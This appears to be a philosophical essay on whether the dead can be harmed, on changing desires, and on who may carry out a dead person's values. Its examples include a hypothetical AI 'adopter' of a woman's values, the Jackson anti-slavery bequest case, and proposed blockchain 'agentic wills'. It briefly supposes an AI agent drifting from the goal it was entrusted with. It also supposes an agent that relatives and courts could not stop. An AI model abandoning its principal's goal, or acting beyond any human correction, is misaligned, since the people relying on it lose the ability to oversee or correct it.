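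The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Brandt thought that someone planning for the boy's lifetime well-being could ignore this desire. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) considered a much longer-lasting desire. In Boonin's version of the case, a man called Chris wants for years to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday. His tastes start to change a week before the party, and on the day he wants easy listening. If the old desire still counts, his friends harm him by playing easy listening, even though he now wants to hear it.

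Counting only what people want now doesn't solve the problem. Heathwood imagines someone who will want pushpin, a children's game, for one more day and then poetry for the rest of his life, so a permanent supply of pushpin would be a poor gift. One solution is to say that people benefit from something only if they get it while they want it, which also rules out any benefit to Ada after her death. Under this rule, Chris benefits from easy listening, and Heathwood's man benefits from many years of poetry.

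R. M. Hare held a similar view, which Heathwood (2015) suspects may be too narrow. If someone backs out of skydiving on their fortieth birthday and regrets it for years, perhaps jumping was in their interest because of their later desire to have jumped.

Boonin keeps desires about the future but divides them into two kinds. Many are conditional on their own persistence, meaning the person wants something to happen later only if they still want it then. If Chris's wish for rock was like this, his change of taste cancelled it, and easy listening neither satisfied nor frustrated it. Other desires have no such condition. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, gives the example of a Buddhist who wants to be a Buddhist in old age even if she no longer wants to be one by then. When he was young, Parfit wanted to become a poet whatever his older self might prefer.

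If Chris's desire was unconditional, Boonin accepts that easy listening harms him, but only in the sense that his life as a whole goes worse, because it now contains another frustrated desire. The music still makes the rest of his life, from the birthday on, go better. Anyone who finds it absurd that the party harms Chris is probably thinking about the rest of his life, and Boonin agrees that the party doesn't make that part worse.

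Asker argues that this distinction doesn't help when there are no later desires to consider. In one example, Andy wants someone to recite Maya Angelou's poem *Still I Rise* on his eightieth birthday. After careful thought, he changes his mind and wants her *On Aging* instead. Both desires are unconditional. Then a stroke leaves him unable to have any desires about poetry, and his family recites *On Aging* on the day. On Boonin's view, they have frustrated one desire and satisfied another, both in the whole-life sense. So if the two desires were equally strong, the choice of poem makes no difference to Andy. But the choice does seem to matter. If his family had recited *Still I Rise* and he could look on, he would have a fair complaint.

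According to Asker, Andy abandoned his first desire but only lost the second. Abandoning a desire involves changing one's mind, though not necessarily consciously, and having a stroke or dying isn't changing one's mind. Asker defends the principle that an event harms a person if it frustrates a desire that the person won't abandon before the time the desire concerns. The same reasoning applies to a man who wants one of the poems at his funeral.

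Boonin considered this principle and rejected it as ad hoc, since he saw no reason why the way a desire ends should affect whether its frustration is bad for someone. Asker responds by comparing desires to promises. If a gallery owner promises to show an artist's work no matter what, and the artist later says not to bother, the promise no longer binds. It would still bind if the artist had instead fallen into a coma. That seems a good reason to think the distinction isn't ad hoc, though promises and well-being may not work alike.

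Douglas Portmore worries instead that someone might switch between the two poems every week and happen to die in a week of *On Aging*. It seems arbitrary that this desire should count and the other shouldn't. Someone might also give up the work of decades during a brief infatuation. Asker replies that the principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm, so frustrating an abandoned desire could also be bad. The principle could also require the desire to be long-standing and stable, which would rule out the infatuation and the weekly switching. Ada's desire for a clean river would easily meet that requirement.

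### Can the copy keep Ada's desire going?

If a desire can be satisfied only if it exists when the desired thing happens, the adopter might seem useful for as long as it cares about the river. Ada is dead when the filter starts, but the adopter still wants a clean river, and that desire came from her.

But the adopter's desire belongs to the adopter, and the rule requires the same person to want the thing and to get it. Rock music at Chris's party doesn't benefit him just because a guest still loves it, even if the guest got the taste from him.

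*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends the stricter rule that people benefit from something only while they want it, have it and are aware that they have it. Its example is an author under a repressive regime whose friend smuggles his manuscript abroad. The book does very well, but the author never finds out, so on this view he gains nothing. Ada would have gained nothing even from a filter installed in her lifetime if no one had told her about it, and the adopter's awareness of the river wouldn't count as hers.

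In his 2006 paper, Heathwood preferred a theory on which what benefits people is believing that they are getting what they want, including what they want for the future. So Chris benefited, all those years, from expecting rock music. On this theory, the agent may have done Ada some good before it started work, if she spent her last months believing that it would get the river clean. Nothing the adopter does later can undo that benefit, because it came from her belief and didn't depend on what happened to the river.

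A persistence condition can take two forms. Someone might want a thing "if I still want it then" or "unless I change my mind". These are equivalent for Chris, but not for someone who dies. Ada no longer wants anything, so the first condition would cancel her desire, but the second wouldn't, because she never changed her mind. The second seems closer to what most people mean. A woman who says "I want my sister to have the piano, unless I change my mind" doesn't mean that her death would cancel the arrangement.

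Both conditions also contain the word "I", so an adopter that copied Ada's wording would have conditions that refer to itself. The adopter's desire for a clean river would lapse if it changed its mind, which is probably harmless, since it would have stopped wanting the river clean anyway. But an executor that read the condition this way would make the serious mistake of stopping work on the river because an agent other than Ada had taken up bats.

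Ada could have told the engineers that she wanted the river clean for as long as the adopter, having thought about it, agreed. The adopter's change of mind would then cancel her desire, but only because she had set that condition.

### Whose desire has the copy dropped?

Without such an arrangement, the adopter can abandon only its own desire. Ada never abandoned hers. She lost it by dying, much as Andy lost his through the stroke. Similarly, Ada could have released the people who promised her they would look after the river, but the adopter can't release them by announcing that it no longer cares about rivers, and neither could Mia.

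Suppose the mill never installs the filter. The views then give different answers about who is worse off.

| View | Is the dirty river bad for Ada? | Is it bad for the adopter, which no longer cares? |
|---|---|---|
| A desire counts only while the person has it | No, because her desire ended when she died | No |
| Boonin, if the desire was unconditional | Yes, for her life as a whole | Yes for its life as a whole, but not for the rest of its life |
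| Abandoned desires don't count, but lost ones do | Yes, because she never changed her mind | No, because it did |

The adopter's column assumes that the adopter can fare well or badly. Ada's column would be the same if the adopter had stayed loyal to the river.

The adopter could also lose the desire without abandoning it. If the mill's owners break into its files and delete its desire for a clean river, the adopter has not changed its mind in Asker's sense, and its case resembles Andy's. Someone who thinks lost desires still count should say that the dirty river is bad for the adopter as well as for Ada. In practice, it may be hard to tell a deletion from a change of heart, particularly if an engineer has altered the system slightly in each of several updates. Asker admits that the distinction is unclear in people too, since many human desires come and go without any decision.

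A complete copy of Ada's mind is a harder case. On a theory that counts a single copy, started as she died, as the same person, the copy's change of mind is hers, and she has lost her desire for the river as people ordinarily lose desires. The answer is less clear if the copy was made long before. Parfit considered an old man about to die whose replica has been living its own life for forty years. He agreed that the man's relation to this replica is not nearly as good as ordinary survival, though it would be about as good if the replica had matched him ten days ago. *Persons in Prospect* remarks that Parfit doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that over forty years each man forms many desires that the other never had. If so, the replica's decision to give up an old ambition is little evidence of whether the dying man still has it.

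### What Ada would have wanted

Someone might defend the adopter by saying that Ada would also have come to favor bats if she had lived and learned what it learned. Asker doubts that this would matter. It seems plausible that a person's well-being depends on the desires they actually have, not on changes of mind that never happened. But many philosophers have thought that it depends on what people would want under better conditions.

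Murphy (1999) quotes two accounts of what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick says it is what they would desire if they could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what getting it would be like. Brandt counts something as part of a person's welfare only if they would want it when fully rational. Heathwood reports a difficulty that James Griffin raised. Griffin might want caviar if he had a trained palate, but giving it to him now would not benefit him.

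Peter Railton's theory avoids this by asking instead what a fully informed version of the person would want for the actual person, with all their present limits. Griffin's informed self might love caviar and still advise against serving it to him. In Ada's case, we would ask what an Ada who knew everything about dye, trout, bats and the mill's accounts would want for the Ada who lived beside the river.

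An informed self might despise the person it is supposed to advise. Heathwood imagines Griffin's informed self thinking that anyone so uncultivated ought to be shot. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person, but then the theory is circular, because it explains what is good for Griffin by appealing to someone who wants what is good for Griffin.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a related standard for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called this a great science-fiction notion but thought it hopelessly infeasible. He argued that people grasp their values mostly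 through empathy and practice, not in words, and that an AI would learn them best by living and working among people.

Goertzel's method sounds like what happened to the adopter during its six years of work. But experience can lead away from what Ada would have wanted on reflection. Suppose the engineers had made two adopters from her file and placed one in an office shared with an angling club and the other in an office shared with a bat charity. Six years later, one wants trout and the other wants bats. They began with identical values and both have learned a good deal, but they can't both have arrived at what Ada would have wanted. Perhaps there is no single answer, because more knowledge could have led her either way, in which case neither adopter can claim to speak for her better judgement.

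Extrapolating Ada's values also differs from adopting them in who does the reflecting. Extrapolation starts from the whole person, including the memories, temper and loyalties that her response to an argument would have depended on. The adopter has her list of values but reasons about them in its own way. Even a perfect extrapolation might not reach a stable set of values, since, as Heathwood points out, a fully informed person can still start or stop wanting something for its own sake.

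Still, some of the adopter's changes could be good evidence about Ada. For example, it might turn against the filter after reading a study showing that the filter would poison wells downstream. It would still want clean water and would only have learned something about how to get it. If the study turned out to be a fraud, it would go back to asking for a filter. Ada would very likely have done the same, so an executor should take the adopter's objection seriously. The bats are different, because the adopter came to care about something else without discovering anything about the river.

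### The dispute over "Value Deathism"

Goertzel's post also started an argument about the values of humanity's successors. He doubted that human value is particularly fragile, writing that it has always changed, already takes many forms, and will probably keep evolving together with AI. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that it would be acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'. Vladimir Nesov, who made the comparison with file offsets, objected in *Value Deathism*. The title refers to people who persuade themselves that death is an illusion, or even a good thing, because it is almost impossible to avoid. Nesov thought Goertzel and Hanson were treating value drift, the gradual change in what an agent or its successors value, in the same way.

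He argues that if later agents have different values, they will shape the future to suit those values, making it worse by our values than it could have been. This is true whether the change takes an afternoon or ten thousand years. Slow change feels more normal, but it can lead to the same values. Even if drift is impossible to prevent, that doesn't make the loss acceptable.

Several people replied that the new future would be better by the new values. Nesov could accept this, because by "our values" he meant a fixed standard that doesn't depend on who is alive later or what they think. One of his defenders argued that nobody would accept a thousand dollars a year until death on condition that someone tortured their family a minute afterwards. People already care about what happens when they're no longer there, as Ada did about the river.

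The comparison with death was less successful. One participant thought it superficial, because whether death is bad isn't a confusing question, while people who think about the ethics of AI are often confused for good reason. A stronger reply was that many of our ancestors condemned lending money at interest, and might have changed their minds if they had seen how useful loans could be. A third participant expected their own values to change as they saw more of the future, and wanted them to. If they couldn't be there, they thought the next best thing was for others who had seen it to decide.

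Much of this is compatible with Nesov's position. Someone who wants their values to improve with knowledge loses nothing by their own standards when that happens. The remaining disagreement is about changes that present values wouldn't endorse, such as a slide into endless drudgery because competition favors it. Learning also may not lead everyone to the same values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with very different worldviews agree on health, wealth and autonomy, and that some moral disputes are really about facts, but argues that this supports expecting only very limited kinds of convergence.

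Hanson's best argument is about what it would take to prevent drift. He made it in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. As change speeds up, he argued, each generation lives alongside younger and more powerful people whose values it dislikes, and it matters little whether those successors are machines or humans. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Guaranteeing success would require controlling every team that might build a successor with the wrong values. Hanson called people who want this "value totalitarians". He pointed out that we are revolted by children so thoroughly indoctrinated that they can't question what they were taught, though he granted that the option deserves consideration.

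One response was that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant doesn't give it a child's claims on us. Whoever builds an AI also has to choose some design for it, and choosing a friendly one is no more brainwashing than choosing an unfriendly one. Another commenter thought that disagreements between human generations over which god to worship or whom to fight are tiny compared with the gap between people and a machine whose goal is to turn the Earth into computer hardware.

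Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, answered that the reasoning behind such fears applies too widely. If we must expect the worst from a mind because we can't predict what it will want after training, then we must also expect the worst from any descendants whom culture or natural selection has changed. A commenter there compared values to the design of an engine. An engineer who understands engines can change the blueprint without ruining it, but random changes will ruin it sooner or later. The comparison fits the lending example, in which someone had a reason to change. It fits human history less well, because a great deal of cultural change was neither random nor designed, and much of it seems to have turned out well.

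It is hard to judge from where we are whether it really did, and Hanson himself came to worry about this. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he observed that changes in values about work, family or death usually end a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be pleased. He asked how far we can trust those stories. His worry is fairly close to Nesov's suspicion of people who call drift business as usual. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace said it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks good. Hanson asked whether AI would only make values change faster or would also change them in a new way.

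*The Desire Machine* shows why we can't judge a change in someone's values by the old values alone or by the new ones alone. Nearly every change, including growing up, is a mistake when judged by the desires the person had before it. If we use the desires they have afterwards, the best change is whichever one makes them easiest to please. The paper's example is a machine that alters people's brains so that they want whatever happens, which leaves them all satisfied but means that none of them ever tries to improve anything again.

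Persistence conditions offer a middle position between these extremes, at least for working out what an earlier person loses. If Ada wanted a brass band at the summer fair only as long as people enjoyed it, later generations can switch to jazz without frustrating her desire. Her desire for a clean river had no such condition, so if the town and the adopter both stop caring and the river stays filthy, she doesn't get what she wanted. Nesov's argument works for desires without such a condition, but it doesn't show that people have the right to enforce them on everyone who comes later, which is what Hanson mostly objects to.

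Drift may also become easier to prevent, at least in machines. If Forethought is right that advanced AI could preserve detailed values without loss, the engineers might be able to build an adopter that never gives up on the river. Ada would probably have liked that at sixty. But at eighteen she wanted the mill to expand, because her father worked there, and an adopter that kept the values she held then would have spent the next forty years working against her.

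## Can someone carry out a dead person's values without sharing them?

Suppose that, as well as talking to the engineers, Ada made an ordinary will, which left a fund for the river with a solicitor called Pugh. Pugh thinks the mill is the best thing in the town. He knows what Ada wanted and has the money to do it, but he rather hopes the filter won't work. If he buys the filter anyway, he is acting on Ada's values only because they are hers.

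### Where an executor's authority comes from

An executor collects a dead person's property, pays the debts and distributes the rest as the will directs. A trustee holds property for other people or for a purpose, sometimes for decades. Both have their authority because the dead person chose them and the courts back that choice, so it does not depend on their agreeing with the will. Pugh was free to turn the job down, but now that he has accepted it, he holds the money only because Ada meant it for the river. If he spent it on something he preferred, he would be using her money to make a gift of his own.

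Gray (1867) explained in *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, a case about a Boston will, that a private trust, such as a fund for Mia, could tie up property only for the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years, but a charitable trust could last forever. Gray counted a gift as charitable if its purpose was lawful and it benefited an indefinite number of people in one of several ways, including public works, so a fund for the river would probably have qualified. If Pugh did nothing, no individual could sue, because no particular person is entitled to a clean river, so the attorney general could take the matter to court for the public.

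The adopter may want the river clean far more than Pugh does, but it has none of his obligations, because adopting Ada's values isn't a promise to her. If it also accepted her money on trust, it has the same obligations as Pugh and must keep paying for the river even if it later cares only about bats.

### A bequest against slavery that outlived slavery

Gray's case concerned the will of Francis Jackson, an opponent of slavery who died in 1861. He left $10,000 to a board of trustees, including the abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, to spend on books, newspapers, speeches and lectures that would turn public opinion against slavery and so end it. Another $2,000 was for people who escaped from the slave states, and $5,000 was for winning women the vote and the other civil rights that men had. His children would receive the income from most of the rest for life, after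 which it would go to the same causes.

Some of his heirs disputed these gifts, and while the judges were still considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. The heirs' lawyers then argued that Jackson had wanted to free the slaves, not to feed, clothe or educate them. They said that he had got what he wanted now that the slaves were free, so his family should have the money.

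The court relied instead on the doctrine of cy-près, from the law French for "as near as possible". When someone leaves money to trustees for a charitable purpose and changed circumstances later make the directions impossible or unlawful to follow, a court can redirect the money to a use as close as possible to what the donor intended. The purpose must have been lawful and achievable when the donor died, and the donor must not have limited the gift to one particular institution or method. Gray insisted that judges may not change directions that trustees can still follow just because another use would be wiser or more convenient.

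English courts had already faced similar cases. Queen Elizabeth had founded a hospital for forty lepers, and when leprosy had almost disappeared from England, the court gave the revenues to a general infirmary, which had to give lepers preference. In 1670 a Lady Mico left £1,000 to redeem poor slaves. After Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, the court let her fund pay for schools for the freed people. But a legacy for continuing a magazine called *The Voice of Humanity* failed. The magazine had stopped appearing some twenty years before the money became available, and the judge thought the donor had meant to support that magazine and not its principles in general.

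Much depends on how broadly a court describes what the donor wanted. In deciding whether Jackson's largest gift was charitable, Gray took its immediate purpose to be teaching the public that slavery was a sin, and its ultimate object to be ending slavery in the United States. Later in the opinion, when he considered the effect of abolition, he described the ultimate object as bettering the condition of Black people in the country. Almost all of that work remained after slavery ended, although the object he had first described was complete.

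Some evidence supported the broader reading. Jackson had hoped that the trustees would become a permanent organisation, and his separate gift to fugitives showed that he cared about what happened to people after they escaped. He had also written that the women's rights board should last until women had equal rights, but had set no end for the other board. This omission may support the broader reading, though perhaps in 1861 it hadn't occurred to him that slavery might be gone within five years. He probably would have preferred schools for freed people to a larger inheritance for his heirs, but he didn't state this in the will.

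| Jackson's gift | What the court did with it |
|---|---|
| $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery | Upheld it, and directed what was left to a society that ran schools for freed people in the South |
| $2,000 for people escaping slavery | Upheld it, and directed the remaining $1,049.90 to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped |
| $5,000 to win legal rights for women | Held it void, because a campaign to change the law wasn't a charity |
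| A third of the remaining estate, eventually for the women's campaign | Held that part void too, and left it to the heirs |
| Two thirds of the remaining estate, eventually for the anti-slavery trustees | Held each third good if the son or daughter who had the income died leaving no children, which nobody could yet know |

The court knowingly declined to carry out some of Jackson's wishes. Gray suspected that Jackson would have been delighted to see the second gift spent on helping people escape slavery in defiance of federal law. But the trustees could also have spent it on food, medicine and shelter, or on buying out the slaveholders' claims, so Gray upheld the gift for lawful uses only. Jackson had also written that his trustees should answer to nobody. Gray held this instruction void, because a donor couldn't have the permanence that the law gives to charities while removing the public's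 means of checking on them.

### The trustees who knew what Jackson wanted

Before the court chose the schools, four of the seven active trustees had asked to give part of the larger fund to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper that sold at most 3,000 copies. Jackson had named newspapers, but not schools, among the means to be used. The official who examined the proposals rejected this one because the paper had been founded to bring about abolition, which had happened, and would do little for the people Jackson had wanted to help.

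The trustees received the money at the start of 1868 and paid none of it to the schools. Chapman wrote in *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869) that Phillips and three others, including a trustee also named Jackson, were willing to give the schools no more than $5,000. They wanted to spend the rest on securing the vote for Black people, which they believed the donor would have preferred if he were alive.

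They may well have been right about him, since he had left a good deal of money to a campaign for women's votes. But the court wouldn't reopen its decision, and Chapman added that it couldn't have approved their plan anyway, because the purpose was political. Garrison and the other two were ready to pay the schools, but the four preferred to lose their positions, and the court removed them.

These men probably shared Jackson's values about as fully as anyone could, and this seems to have made them worse at following instructions, because they trusted their own sense of what he would have wanted. Pugh might have sent the schools a cheque immediately. But he would have been a poor choice for the original job, because Jackson let his trustees choose the books, speakers and places, and someone who hoped the campaign would fail could have picked dull speakers without breaking any rule. An executor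 who doesn't share the dead person's values does best when the instructions are detailed. When they leave much to discretion, it helps if the executor cares about the result, or at least about doing the job well.

### Deciding as the patient would have decided

Pugh has a will to follow, but people who make medical decisions for someone else often have no written instructions. The standard of substituted judgment requires them to decide as the patient would have decided if able to. It differs from the best-interests standard, which asks what would be good for the patient, and from extrapolation, which asks what a better-informed version of the patient would want. Suppose Mia's mother, Ada, is unconscious in her last week, and Mia badly wants a few more days with her. If Mia is sure that Ada would have refused a breathing machine, substituted judgment requires Mia to refuse it for her, even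 though Mia doesn't share the value she is carrying out.

One view of this standard is that it exists to get patients the treatment they would have chosen. The best decision-maker is then whoever or whatever predicts that choice most accurately, and a rule built from opinion surveys could replace relatives if it predicted better than they do. Another view is that the standard exists to respect the patient, which takes more than a matching outcome. If the hospital tossed a coin and it happened to give the answer Ada would have given, she would get the treatment she wanted, but nobody would have considered her wishes. A survey rule is right more often than a coin, but it doesn't take her own views into account either. A model trained on Ada's letters does better in this respect, because its answer depends on what she wrote.

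Both views seem to describe something that patients can want. If Ada didn't want to spend her last days on a machine, keeping her off it satisfies that value, however the doctors decided. If she wanted people who knew her to make the decision, an accurate prediction from a computer doesn't satisfy that. Doctors could ask patients which matters more to them while they can still answer.

A signed instruction gives an authority that even a perfect prediction doesn't, because it records a choice the person made. Knowing that Ada would have sold her house for a certain price doesn't entitle anyone to move in and leave the money on the table. Substituted judgment may still be the best available standard for someone who left no instructions, but it relies on a guess about what that person would have chosen, whereas Pugh's authority comes from something Ada did.

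### Software that acts for the dead

Hu and Long imagine replacing people like Pugh with a program that would execute an "agentic will." The program, or agent, would run on a blockchain, a shared computer record that no single party can alter. Hu and Long have drafted a technical standard for it. On their website, an AI interviewer asks participants what the agent may say, spend and refuse, and follows up on contradictions, such as giving the agent duties that cost money while forbidding it to have any. Participants can revise their answers over several weeks. They can also talk to a simulation of their agent, watch it deal with a grieving relative, an impostor or an unexpected request, and rewrite any clause that worked badly.

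The rest has been proposed but not built. To activate an agent, someone would have to report the death and put up money they would lose if the person turned out to be alive. Registries and witnesses could supply evidence, other people could challenge it, and any genuine sign of life would stop the process. Hu and Long admit that a fund released when somebody dies is in effect a bounty on that person's life. Once active, the agent would spend no more than its investments earned, so it could keep running indefinitely.

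So far the project has studied what people ask for, not whether an agent would carry it out faithfully. Its early findings are a few individual cases and impressions. One participant wanted an agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones. Another, whose family makes offerings to its ancestors, wanted an agent that would bless the grandchildren every year, and liked the idea that they could send it money for its computing costs. Some Buddhist participants wanted an agent to keep giving in their name through all their later lives, although their tradition teaches letting go. Christian participants were willing to let an agent speak about them but not as them.

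Relatives and courts couldn't stop the agent unless the person had agreed to a method in advance, such as a joint decision by descendants. This resembles the freedom from supervision that Jackson tried to give his trustees, except that here the software would enforce it. Hu and Long recognize the danger and describe the need to trust living people as a safety valve, since a trustee or a judge can adapt old instructions when circumstances change. Franz Kafka trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we have *The Trial* because Brod refused. A faithful agent would have burned it. Most readers are probably glad that Brod disobeyed, but that doesn't mean he did what Kafka wanted.

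Even if the text of a will can't change, someone still has to interpret it. If Jackson had signed an agentic will, his agent would have had money in 1866 to end slavery, which had already been abolished. It could have kept paying for speeches, funded schools instead or stopped spending. In the real case, judges heard three rounds of argument over several years before deciding what to do with his gifts. The agent would have had to decide on its own, and nobody could have appealed a bad decision.

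*The Making of Digital Ghosts* recommends much tighter limits on AI likenesses of the dead. People should authorise their own likeness while alive, after being told what it will involve, and those who talk to it should also consent. The likeness should use only material the person provided for the purpose, and it shouldn't invent memories or develop beyond the limits the person set. Heirs or executors should be able to revise, pause or retire it.

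One argument for consent is that such a likeness will say things the person never said. Someone might be happy for their family to read their diary but not for a program to make new statements from it. In 2025, an Arizona court watched an AI video that Christopher Pelkey's family had made after he was killed in a road-rage shooting. In it, he appeared to speak forgivingly to the man who shot him. The paper objects that dying in that way might have changed his views, and that no material from his life could show whether it had. Any likeness has a similar problem with events later than the material it is based on.

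These limits seem right for a program that comforts relatives, but a program that followed them wouldn't get the river cleaned. The paper itself suggests that future agents that carry out a person's ethical wishes may be benign. If Ada clearly agreed to such an agent, its power to act is less worrying when a living trustee can stop it and a court can supervise the trustee. Her consent to the interviews wouldn't be enough, because letting someone write down what she wanted doesn't authorize a program to hire lawyers in her name.

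### Can there be duties to the dead without posthumous harm?

Even if nothing that happens now can harm Ada, Pugh may still have to do as she asked. Ernest Partridge argued that the dead have no interests, but he still thought it wrong to slander them or ignore their wills. He explained that living people care about what will happen after they die, so they make wills and exact promises to protect what they care about. Those who survive them have the same concerns and will want their own wills honoured. Everyone therefore has a reason to keep up the practice, which protects the interests of the living.

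Partridge accepted the awkward consequence that secret slander doesn't harm even a living person if it makes no difference to their life, though he thought it was still wrong. His account also has trouble with wrongs to the dead that are never discovered. Suppose only Pugh knows about the fund, and he spends it on the mill without anyone ever finding out. Nobody loses confidence in wills. Partridge could say that the practice depends on people who don't make exceptions for themselves, even in private. That is true, but it suggests that Pugh mainly wrongs the rest of us, when he seems to have cheated Ada.

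Rights might explain this better. Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, discusses the theory that people have a right when someone else's duty protects their interests or, in a stricter version, when their interests are weighty enough to justify the duty. Bowen argues that the dead can have such rights, but only because they have interests, since events after death can still be good or bad for them. This argument works only if posthumous harm is possible, so it can't replace an explanation based on that harm. Someone who agrees with Partridge about interests will reject both posthumous harm and these rights.

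The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer had instead based the rights of the dead on their continuing presence in other people's lives. Bowen objects that Shakespeare would then keep his rights for far longer than a person who died without friends or family, which seems unfair. The main rival to the interest theory holds that a right gives its holder some control over another person's duty, such as the power to waive it. The dead can't waive anything, so they have no rights on that theory, but the theory also has difficulty explaining the rights of small children.

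Even if Ada has no rights now, Pugh could still have a duty that concerns her. Bowen compares this with animals. If animals had no rights, we might still have a duty not to hurt them, owed to their owners or to nobody in particular. Pugh might similarly owe it to the town to clean the river. But breaking that duty would not wrong Ada herself, so Mia could not resent it on her mother's behalf.

Promises may supply this without posthumous harm. In Bowen's example, someone promises to meet a friend at a bar and doesn't turn up. The friend leaves before having a drink and gets a lot of work done the next day. The friend is better off overall, yet still seems to have a complaint. Bowen thinks the broken promise sets back the friend's interest in having people keep their word. But someone who denies that the dead have interests could say that the complaint comes from the promise itself. Ada was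 alive when Pugh gave her his word, and she then gained a claim on what he would do later. If he breaks his promise, he wrongs the woman he made it to, even if her life went no worse as a result.

That seems the best account for someone who denies that the dead can be harmed, and it explains why Pugh has to buy a filter he hopes won't work. But it applies only to people who promised Ada something, and neither the mill's owners nor the adopter did.
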